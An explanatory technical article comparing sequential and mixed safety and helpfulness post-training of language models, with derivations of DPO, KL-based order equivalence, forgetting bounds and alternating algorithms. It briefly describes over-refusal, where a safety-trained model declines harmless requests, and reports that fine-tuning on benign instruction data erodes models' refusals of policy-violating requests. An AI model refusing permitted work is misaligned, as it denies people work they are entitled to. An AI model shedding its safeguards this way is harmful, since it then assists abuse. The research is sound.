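# Training safety in a separate stage or mixing it with helpfulness throughout

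## What is being compared?

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant. Developers want the assistant to be helpful, meaning that it does what users ask, and safe, meaning that it avoids causing or assisting harm. A training stage is a run with its own data and objective that starts from the weights the previous run produced. Developers can train for helpfulness and safety in separate stages, one after the other (sequential training), or put examples of both into the same stage (mixed training).

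The choice could matter because later training can damage what earlier training achieved, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is large. Safety training can also lower helpfulness or general capability, an effect known as the safety tax. The two aims conflicted in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where models trained to rank answers using only helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at ranking them by harmlessness, and vice versa.

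### The training methods

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) uses the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to show what post-training changes. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about senators, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, outputs only his name and dates in office.

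Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer. Bad answers do not appear in this loss.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it generates itself. A reward scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as using people's judgements of answers to train a second network, the reward model, which then supplies the scores. For mathematics or code, a program can do the scoring by checking the result or running the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026)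 treats this as a third kind of post-training. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on human preferences with an ordinary classification loss and no RL. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the best possible model for a reward $r$ under a penalty of strength $\beta$:

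$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other, and only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models remain. The loss is

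$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the average taken over the pairs. At the first step the model equals its reference, so $h = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer then becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. Now $h = \log 4$, and with the common setting $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen only to about 0.63, so the pair still pushes. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model drift further before the push fades. Note that the loss rewards a wider gap and nothing else: both answers can lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more.

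Safety data can take any of these formats. An SFT example might consist of a request for help with a burglary and a refusal. A DPO example would add an answer that complies, marked as rejected. Safety training can cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

Safety involves more than refusal, though, particularly for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files, or dispatching firefighters to a burning building. Refusing to dispatch the firefighters may be among the least safe things an agent could do.

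### The designs

For example, a small dataset might have 9,000 helpfulness examples and 1,000 safety examples. Each example has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, so the dataset works for either SFT or DPO. Training updates the model's weights after each batch of 32 examples, so one pass through the dataset takes about 312 updates, or steps.

| Design | What the model trains on, in order | Steps after the last safety example |
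|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 31 steps of safety, then 281 of helpfulness | 281 |
| Safety last | 281 steps of helpfulness, then 31 of safety | 0 |
| Mixed in one stage | 312 steps, with about three safety examples per batch | usually 0 |
| Mixed in every stage | 156 steps of SFT, then 156 of DPO, both with one safety example in ten | usually 0 |
| Alternating batches | nine batches of helpfulness, one of safety, repeated | 9 at most |

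"Mixed in one stage" is ambiguous when a pipeline has several stages. For example, a developer could run SFT on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data, then run DPO on helpfulness data alone. The model would then finish training with a long stretch without safety data, much as in the safety-first design.

Alternating safety and helpfulness examples or batches within one run is a form of interleaving. In practice it differs little from random mixing when the proportions match. Even with random batches of 32 from this dataset, about 3 per cent would contain no safety examples, so roughly 11 of the 312 steps would train only on helpfulness examples.

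Mixed runs can differ in their proportions of safety and helpfulness data. *ACLArena* (2026) distinguishes sampling in proportion to each dataset's size from sampling every task equally. With equal sampling, 312 steps would draw about 5,000 safety examples from a set of 1,000, so each would be used about five times, while nearly half of the helpfulness data would go unused. The two methods could easily produce very different models.

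Replay falls between the sequential and mixed designs. A later stage includes a small share of an earlier stage's data, or training returns briefly to the old data afterwards. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, tested a version in which the second stage kept as little as 1/256 of the earlier material. In the safety-first design here, that would be four examples. They trained on mathematics, code and general conversation, with no safety data, but their names for the designs show how loosely these terms are used. Their "mixed sequential training" mixes code with mathematics in the first stage and then trains on general conversation alone, so it is a sequential design when the question is whether the first skills survive the last stage.

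### Two meanings of "sequential"

A paper on sequential training may be about the order of objectives (safety, helpfulness) or the order of algorithms (SFT, DPO, RL). Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that sequential post-training gives a worse trade-off than joint training. Their stages are DPO on human preference data and SFT on GPT-4 answers, and neither isolates safety. Their result is therefore evidence about whether alternating between two losses works better than running one after the other, but not about whether safety should come first or last. Plaut, by contrast, uses DPO throughout and changes only the objective.

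Whether separate stages work better than mixing can depend on the training algorithm. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code, either mixed or one at a time. Under SFT, mixing raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 per cent relative to the starting model, while separate stages lowered it by 23.1 per cent. Under RL, separate stages raised it by 24.9 per cent and mixing by 12.6 per cent. Most of the drop under SFT came from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31 to 9 per cent; the other three subjects lost between one and five percentage points. Safety may not behave like these reasoning tasks, but a finding about stages under SFT still can't be assumed to hold under RL.

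Developers have less freedom over the order of algorithms than over the order of objectives. RLHF needs a strong starting point, as Lambert notes, so SFT normally precedes it. Combining the two in a single update also takes longer. In one set of experiments, Fernando and colleagues measured more than 50 per cent extra running time when they optimised a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses. No similar constraint requires safety training to come before or after helpfulness training.

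### Why use stages at all?

Developers train safety in a separate stage partly because the data don't arrive together. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* that developers collect preference data for different objectives under different annotation procedures, and want to add a new objective without retraining from scratch. Separate stages probably also make the work easier to organise. Lambert puts the teams that train language models at tens to hundreds of people, and a stage with its own data and tests is easy to assign to one group.

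Avoiding retraining is a weaker reason for a separate safety stage than it may seem, at least for SFT. According to *mSFT* (2026), SFT took about 0.01 per cent of the total training compute of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, so repeating it with safety data mixed in would take almost no compute compared with pretraining. RLHF takes considerably more compute, data and time, and any stage that follows a repeated one must also be rerun.

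### Scoring safety and helpfulness

Some studies have the model answer test prompts and tally the results. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports the share of answers that are harmless, the share of comparisons that the model wins on helpfulness, and the average of the two. The average hides the balance between them, because a model that scores 100 on one measure and 70 on the other gets the same 85 as a model that scores 85 on both.

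Plaut has another language model read each transcript and grade it from 0 to 3, once for safety and once for helpfulness. A total refusal typically earns 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if judged on the safety grade alone. An agent that gathers information, finds a safe approach and then acts can score 3 on both. Under the grader's original instructions, the helpfulness grade depended largely on whether the agent had finished the task safely, so Plaut removed those parts to keep the two grades from measuring the same thing. He also trained on one grader's preferences and tested with a different grader, which guards against a model scoring well only because it learned the first grader's quirks.

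Bhandari and colleagues take fixed pairs of answers and compute the margin, which is how far training has widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers relative to the original model. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but because the model generates no answers, it can't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. The result also depends on the summary statistic. In one run, a harmlessness stage after a helpfulness stage raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.622 to 1.230, while the share of helpfulness pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3 to 57.4 per cent. Large gains on some pairs had outweighed losses on many others. Bhandari and colleagues read the run as a loss of helpfulness, which seems right, but the average margin alone would have supported the opposite conclusion.

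Comparing models on two scores requires a definition of "better." Suppose model A scores 90 on safety and 60 on helpfulness, B scores 80 and 80, C scores 70 and 75, and D scores 60 and 90. B is better than C because it scores higher on both. A, B and D form the Pareto front, which means that switching from any of them to another model can raise one score only by lowering the other.

If training safety first yields D and training it last yields A, the order has only shifted the balance between safety and helpfulness, and a developer might get the same shift by changing the amount of safety data. The claim that mixing gives a better trade-off is stronger, because it requires mixed models that lie beyond the front of the sequential ones. To show this, an experimenter has to train several models of each kind with different proportions of safety data, since one of each will rarely be enough.

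### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ideally, the runs being compared use the same examples, number of steps, learning rate, reference model and evaluation, and differ only in when each example appears. Published comparisons usually fail to keep at least one of these constant.

Plaut's comparison includes training on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. The combined run used a separate dataset of pairs in which one answer had a clearly higher average of the two grades. This dataset held 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the grader, while the single-objective datasets held 10,151 to 13,380. Plaut gave the combined run three passes over its data instead of one, but it still processed well under half as many pairs as a two-stage run. As Plaut says, too little data could be the reason if the combined model performs poorly.

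The share of safety data is hard to vary on its own. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compares training sets with 0, 15 and 100 per cent safety data, but they contain 60,000, 35,457 and 5,457 examples, so the total changes too. Using equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples does not guarantee that they influence the model equally. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), whose method trains on 30,000 examples of each kind in one stage, reports that a naive mix tends to tilt the model towards the helpfulness data.

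Making safety training a separate stage also changes the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Both Plaut and Bhandari and colleagues raise the rate over the first tenth of a stage and then lower it along a cosine curve. In the safety-last design, the 31 safety steps would go through that whole schedule. If the same examples came at the end of a single 312-step run and the rate decayed to zero, the model would train on them at less than 3 per cent of the peak rate. They would then change the weights far less, even though the order of examples would be identical.

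It may be impossible to give staged and mixed training the same reference model without making the test unrealistic. In both of these studies, the second DPO stage uses the first stage's output as its reference, as developers commonly do. The penalty then limits how far the model moves from its first-stage state, not from the original model. A single mixed run keeps the original model as its reference throughout, so the same $\beta$ constrains the two designs differently.

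Bhandari and colleagues nearly isolate the effect of order. They use the same settings for both orders and up to 9,000 pairs per stage for their safety data. However, they include no mixed run for comparison, and they use one random seed, while Plaut used three. Both studies fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, so neither directly tests the effect of training all the weights.

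## Why would the order of training matter?

The order of training can matter because real post-training violates most of the strict conditions under which it would make no difference. If those conditions held, training on safety first, on helpfulness first, or on both together would produce the same model.

### When order makes no difference

Consider one prompt, and suppose that training can set the probability $\pi(y)$ of each possible answer independently. The first stage gives each answer a helpfulness score $r(y)$ and penalises departure from the reference model with strength $\beta$. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The stage maximises

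$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let $\pi_r(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, as in the DPO derivation. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi_r$ gives

$$J_r(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r),$$

so the best possible model is $\pi_r$ itself. Now add a safety stage with scores $g(y)$, penalty strength $\beta'$ and $\pi_r$ as its reference model. By the same argument, it ends at

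$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_r(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta'}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\frac{g(y)}{\beta'}\right).$$

Running safety training first multiplies by the same two factors in the opposite order, so it produces the same model. A joint run with reward $r+(\beta/\beta')g$ and penalty strength $\beta$ also produces that model.

The rewritten objective explains why the safety stage needs no helpfulness data. The safety stage penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$, and a model's shortfall on the helpfulness objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$, so the safety stage is in effect still training for helpfulness.

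Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, proved a version of this for developers who want the most helpful model whose average safety score reaches a threshold. If some model's average score exceeds the threshold, the problem is equivalent to training with $\lambda^*$ times the safety score added to the reward, for some weight $\lambda^*$. Training for helpfulness and then for safety, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta/\lambda^*$ in the safety stage, then produces the best model that meets the threshold, and either objective can come first. The proof relies on $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$, so it holds for this KL penalty and not for other measures of how far a model moves from its starting point. In their experiments, the two orders gave broadly comparable models, with exceptions at some settings.

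For example, suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the model can comply, partly help (by explaining how locks work and suggesting a locksmith) or refuse. These answers score 2, 1 and 0 for helpfulness and −3, 1 and 1 for safety. With $\beta=\beta'=1$, each stage multiplies each answer's probability by $e$ to the power of its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the first stage trains for helpfulness, the products are $0.5e^2\approx 3.69$, $0.3e\approx 0.82$ and 0.2, and dividing by their total of 4.71 gives the second row below.

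| Training | Comply | Partly help | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Safety only | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Both at once | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The model's average helpfulness score rises from 1.30 to 1.74 in the first stage, then drops to 0.88 in the safety stage. Someone testing the model after each stage would probably report forgetting, but joint training also gives 0.88. So a drop in helpfulness during a later safety stage doesn't by itself show that the order was wrong or that mixing would have done better. The drop may just result from the chosen weight on safety. Halving $\beta'$ would double that weight and cut the probability of complying from 6 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, again in either order.

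The equivalence holds only if the second stage uses the first stage's result as its reference. If the safety stage kept the starting model as its reference, its best model would be the one in the "safety only" row, whatever the helpfulness stage had achieved.

### How real training departs from the ideal

Ordinary SFT falls outside the ideal case. It has no penalty for moving away from the previous model, and at its optimum it reproduces the mix of answers in its own data. If the safety examples always refuse the lock question and the helpfulness examples always answer it, the outcome depends only on which stage comes last. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes SFT as a special case of RL, but its reward contains the model's current probability of the answer, so the derivation above, which needs fixed scores, doesn't apply.

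Limited data can cause problems even for DPO and RL. Suppose the safety data compare complying with refusing and never include the partly helpful answer. DPO can learn from these pairs that refusing should score four points higher than complying, but the pairs contain no information about partial help. A simple model with one adjustable score per answer would raise the score for refusing by 2, lower the score for complying by 2 and leave the score for partial help unchanged. Together with the helpfulness stage, this gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the model now refuses more than half the time. The limited data have caused over-refusal, but training in either order gives these same probabilities.

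The error bounds that Wachi and colleagues derive also apply equally to either order, because they concern the model that is best for the estimated sum of the scores. The bounds contain a factor that grows as $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ combines the uncertainty in the estimated helpfulness and safety scores with the error in $\lambda$. The uncertainty is largest for answers unlike those in the data. With $\Gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 7.4; with $\beta=1$, it is about 1.2. These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that both scores are linear in a shared set of features.

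Data coverage does depend on order when the model generates its own training answers, as in RL. In the lock example, about 25 of 32 sampled answers would comply after the helpfulness stage, so the safety reward would have many answers to correct. After a safety stage, fewer than one in 32 would comply on average, so a helpfulness stage would rarely sample a compliant answer and reward it. This could matter in a run of a few hundred steps, though it wouldn't with unlimited sampling.

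The order of training algorithms can have a related effect. *SRFT* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on reasoning tasks became close to deterministic, and that SFT after RL did worse on every benchmark than the usual SFT before RL. That experiment doesn't involve safety, but it suggests that an earlier stage can make a model harder to train in a later one.

#### Shared weights

The ideal case also assumes that training can adjust each answer to each prompt separately. In a neural network, the same weights produce all of them. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, worked out what this does to two consecutive updates. Take losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and a learning rate $\eta$. An update on $L_1$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\nabla L_1(\theta)$, and the update on $L_2$ then uses the gradient at this new position. Expanding that gradient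 around $\theta$ gives

$$\theta_{1\to 2}=\theta-\eta(\nabla L_1+\nabla L_2)+\eta^2 H_2\nabla L_1+O(\eta^3),$$

where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_2$ (its Hessian), which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The reverse order has $\eta^2H_1\nabla L_2$ in place of the last explicit term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{1\to 2}-\theta_{2\to 1}=\eta^2\,(H_2\nabla L_1-H_1\nabla L_2)+O(\eta^3).$$

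The quantity in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two gradients, a standard object in differential geometry. If the bracket is zero everywhere, following the two gradients in tiny steps gives the same result in either order. This happens, for example, when each loss depends on a separate set of weights. Dherin expects the bracket to be small for two batches from the same task and large when the data change sharply. This fits with how people commonly train models, ignoring the order of batches within a shuffled dataset but worrying about the order of stages.

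Dherin conjectures that a non-zero bracket is linked to catastrophic forgetting, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) considers the bracket as a possible early warning of it. But a non-zero bracket and forgetting are distinct. For example, the losses $L_1=x$ and $L_2=-x$ for a single weight $x$ have zero second derivatives, so the bracket is zero and the order of updates makes no difference. Yet the objectives conflict completely under any schedule, because each update on $L_2$ exactly undoes an update on $L_1$.

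Mixing also introduces a bias. Dherin shows that a single update on the weighted sum $\alpha L_1+\gamma L_2$ behaves as if the loss also contained $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\alpha\gamma\,\langle\nabla L_1,\nabla L_2\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the gradients over the shared weights. To lower this term, training drifts towards regions where the gradients point in opposite directions, which can slow progress on both losses. The term is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, so the effect should be modest in most fine-tuning.

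#### Prompts that the later stage never sees

Shared weights also weaken the penalty that made the ideal case work. RL and DPO constrain the model only through the prompts in the current stage, so a helpfulness stage with no dangerous requests doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model answers them. Fernando and colleagues argue for this reason that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the data shift between stages.

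Suppose a single weight $w$ affects refusals on two prompts. The model refuses a dangerous request with probability $\sigma(w+2)$ and a harmless one with probability $\sigma(w-2)$, which are 88 and 12 per cent at $w=0$. A helpfulness stage then trains only on the harmless request, and lowers $w$ to about $-2.6$, where the model refuses that request 1 per cent of the time. This also reduces refusals of the dangerous request to 36 per cent. If the stage penalizes KL divergence from the earlier model, the penalty applies only to the harmless prompt, where the divergence is only about 0.09. The divergence on the dangerous prompt is 0.77, but training doesn't measure it there.

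A network with billions of weights can separate the two prompts much better than this. How well it does so after ordinary fine-tuning has to be measured. If the later stage did include the dangerous prompt, even without a safety label, a penalty on departures on that prompt would counteract the change.

### How much a later stage can undo

A simple bound relates forgetting to two quantities: how sharply the first loss curves around its minimum, and how far the later stage moves the weights. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive it as follows. Let training on $L_1$ end at weights $w_1$, and let later training on $L_2$ end at $w_2=w_1+\Delta$. Forgetting is the rise in the first loss, $F=L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)$. A second-order Taylor expansion around $w_1$ gives

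$$F\approx\Delta^\top\nabla L_1(w_1)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_1\Delta.$$

If the first stage converged, the gradient at $w_1$ is close to zero and the first term drops out. At a minimum, no direction has negative curvature, and none curves more than the largest eigenvalue of $H_1$, written $\lambda_{\max}$. Hence

$$F\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Doubling the distance the weights move quadruples the bound, while doubling the curvature only doubles it. The Taylor expansion is the weakest step. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, but defend it with evidence that the loss of a very large network is almost convex near its minima. The bound also assumes that training converges, which is doubtful for language models because a stage often makes only one pass through its data.

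#### A one-weight example

The bound is exact for a quadratic loss with a single weight $x$. Let the safety loss be $2x^2$, which has its minimum at 0 and curvature 4, and let the helpfulness loss be $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and curvature 1.

| Training | Final $x$ | Safety loss | Helpfulness loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Safety, then helpfulness to convergence | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
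| Helpfulness, then safety to convergence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both sequences move the weight by the same distance in the second stage, so safety loses four times as much as helpfulness only because its loss function is four times as curved. The example therefore predicts that the objective with the sharper minimum should come later, whichever objective that is. With the curvatures swapped, training safety first would be the better order. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bound to language models and finds sharper minima for two of its three safety tasks than for its capability tasks.

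The joint run does better than either sequence, but so do alternating the two kinds of step and stopping the second stage early. With a learning rate of 0.1, alternating safety and helpfulness steps makes $x$ swing between 0.13 and 0.22, where the total loss is 0.41 and 0.40. A learning rate of 0.01 narrows the swing to between 0.19 and 0.20. After a full safety stage, two helpfulness steps at the higher rate bring $x$ to 0.19 and the total loss to 0.40. The weight reaches 1 only if the helpfulness stage continues to convergence. With many weights, however, the path from one minimum towards the other may not pass through the best compromise, so early stopping is less dependable than this example suggests.

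A penalty can also correct the sequential run. If the helpfulness stage adds a penalty of $2x^2$ for moving away from where the safety stage ended, it stops at exactly 0.2. The penalty has the same curvature as the safety loss, so it fully replaces the missing safety data, much as the KL penalty does in the ideal case. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method for reducing forgetting, approximates this by estimating how important each weight was to the earlier task and penalizing changes to the important ones more heavily.

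#### How loose the bound can be

In a real network, the bound may far exceed the actual forgetting. It is tight only when the later stage moves the weights along the most sharply curved direction. For example, a loss might have 1,000 independent directions, one with curvature 4 and the rest flat. A move of length 1 in the sharp direction raises the loss by 2, the most the bound allows, but a move of the same length in a random direction raises it by only 0.002 on average. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the sum of all the curvatures may predict forgetting better than the largest one when the movement is spread evenly across directions. But fine-tuning on a related task is unlikely to move the weights in a random direction, so neither number is enough to predict how much a given model will forget.

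They also tested the idea on image classifiers, with tasks that rearrange the pixels of handwritten digits in different ways. They trained the network on each task with either an ordinary set-up or a "stable" one, whose dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), learning rate and batch size were designed to lead to wider minima. Average forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used the stable set-up, 4.8 when only the first did, 12.5 when only the second did, and 19.4 when neither did. How the network learned the first task therefore mattered more than how it learned the second. This fits the curvature account, although the set-ups differ in more than the width of the minimum.

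A high learning rate in the first stage tends to lead to wider minima, which later training disturbs less, but a high rate in the second stage moves the weights further from where the first stage left them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest starting with a high rate and lowering it from task to task. In a safety-first pipeline, that would mean using a lower rate for the helpfulness stage, and the model would probably learn less helpfulness as a result.

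### A case where sequential training must fail

An upper bound can't show that sequential training ever does badly. Fernando and colleagues prove a lower bound, which can. Their sequential algorithm takes $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of SFT. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the importance of DPO, and they measure how far the final weights are from the best compromise:

$$G_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta')+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big].$$

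According to the theorem, there are datasets for which longer training does not close the expected gap, which stays above a positive constant for every sufficiently large $T$, whatever the value of $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only one weight and two training examples. One is a DPO pair and the other an SFT answer to a different prompt. The losses in the proof simplify to

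$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\log(1+e^{\theta/2+5}),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\log(1+e^{-\theta/2}).$$

DPO pushes $\theta$ down and SFT pushes it up. For $\lambda=0.5$, the case that the proof works through, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$. Training starts at $\theta=0$. The DPO stage pushes strongly until $\theta$ reaches about −10, then more and more weakly as its loss flattens out. SFT starts from −10 or below and pushes strongly until $\theta$ has climbed back to about 0. The two loss curves are mirror images around −5, and SFT starts at least as far from its flat region as DPO did, so each SFT step pushes at least as hard as the corresponding DPO step. The run therefore ends at or above 0, with all of DPO's progress undone and the average loss more than 0.25 above the best compromise.

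This theorem shows that some datasets are bad, not that all of them are. If both examples pushed $\theta$ in the same direction, the SFT stage would also improve the DPO loss. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) studies sequential training on tasks whose average inputs are at right angles to one another, and gives conditions under which forgetting of the training data vanishes.

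It is less clear whether real data resemble the bad case. Fernando and colleagues compared the prompts in their preference dataset with the nearest prompts in their SFT dataset. Most pairs were only moderately similar, and the similarity came largely from sentence structure rather than meaning. For some of the closer pairs, the preferred DPO answer and the SFT answer had almost nothing in common, which might indicate a conflict. They describe this evidence as less conclusive than their constructed example.

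The theorem also concerns DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, and neither stage has safety as its objective. It does not contradict Wachi and colleagues, because their second stage penalises departures from the first stage's result and the theorem's SFT stage does not.

### Alternating between objectives

Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid the problem by switching objectives within one run. The simpler one, ALRIGHT, chooses an objective at random at each step. With probability $\lambda$ it draws a preference pair and takes a DPO step; otherwise it draws an example answer and takes an SFT step. With $\lambda=0.75$, about three steps in four use DPO. The average update follows the gradient of $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}$, but each step computes only one of the losses, which takes less memory than computing both.

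For a run of $T$ steps with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap from the best compromise is at most of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This expression is about 0.46 at 100 steps, 0.092 at 10,000 and 0.014 at a million, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the problem. The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones. Each step reduces this distance on average, apart from an error caused by the randomness of the data and the coin, and the small learning rate limits how much this error accumulates. The logarithm appears because the guarantee covers the final model instead of an average over the whole run.

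MAXRIGHT replaces the coin with a measurement. Before the main run, the developer trains on each objective alone to estimate the lowest loss it can reach. At each step the algorithm then:

1. draws one DPO example and one SFT example and computes both losses;
2. subtracts the lowest achievable loss from each;
3. multiplies the DPO gap by $\lambda$ and the SFT gap by $1-\lambda$;
4. updates the weights on whichever objective has the larger result.

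Suppose the DPO loss is 0.6 with a best value of 0.4, and the SFT loss is 1.5 with a best value of 1.2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the next step uses SFT. With $\lambda=0.75$, they are 0.15 and 0.075, so the next step uses DPO. To save memory, a variant computes both losses only every $k$ steps. In between, it updates the stored gap for the objective it is training and reuses the old value for the other. If $k$ is too large, the run alternates between the objectives much like training in successive stages. The convergence guarantee covers ALRIGHT but not MAXRIGHT, though both beat sequential training on most measures in the experiments.

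The only properties of DPO and SFT that the ALRIGHT proof uses are convexity (each loss has a single valley) and gradients of limited size. It would therefore also cover alternating between safety and helpfulness examples under a single loss, which is close to ordinary random mixing. Convexity is the harder condition to meet. It holds if training changes only the final layer of weights, which turns the network's internal features into token probabilities. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the features, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and Fernando and colleagues rely on experiments for those cases.

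Switching at every step isn't always necessary. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) describes an experiment in which a linear classifier repeatedly cycled through its tasks, training on each in a long stage. After enough cycles, its decision boundary nearly matched that of a jointly trained classifier. Those tasks had a shared solution, since one boundary could classify every example correctly. The safety and helpfulness losses in the one-weight example have no shared solution, so cycling through full stages there would move $x$ back and forth between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

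## Do refusals survive a later stage without safety data?

When developers fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmless examples, it often refuses less, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of its refusals. RL for reasoning or search seems to have a smaller effect on refusals of plainly harmful requests, though few studies have tested this.

Much of the research on training order doesn't measure refusal. Bhandari and colleagues found that a helpfulness stage cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6 per cent, but that margin compares fixed pairs of answers. Plaut found that 84 per cent of the gains from safety training persisted through helpfulness training, but most of his tasks are legitimate requests that an agent should carry out carefully.

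### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They ran one pass of SFT on two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, using Alpaca or Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 requests that violate OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

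For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after Dolly. For Llama, it rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent after Alpaca, from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent after Dolly, and from 0 to 18.8 per cent after a third dataset, of questions about images. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra passes through Alpaca did not necessarily do so. Safety consistently declined more in some categories, including malware and fraud, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well.

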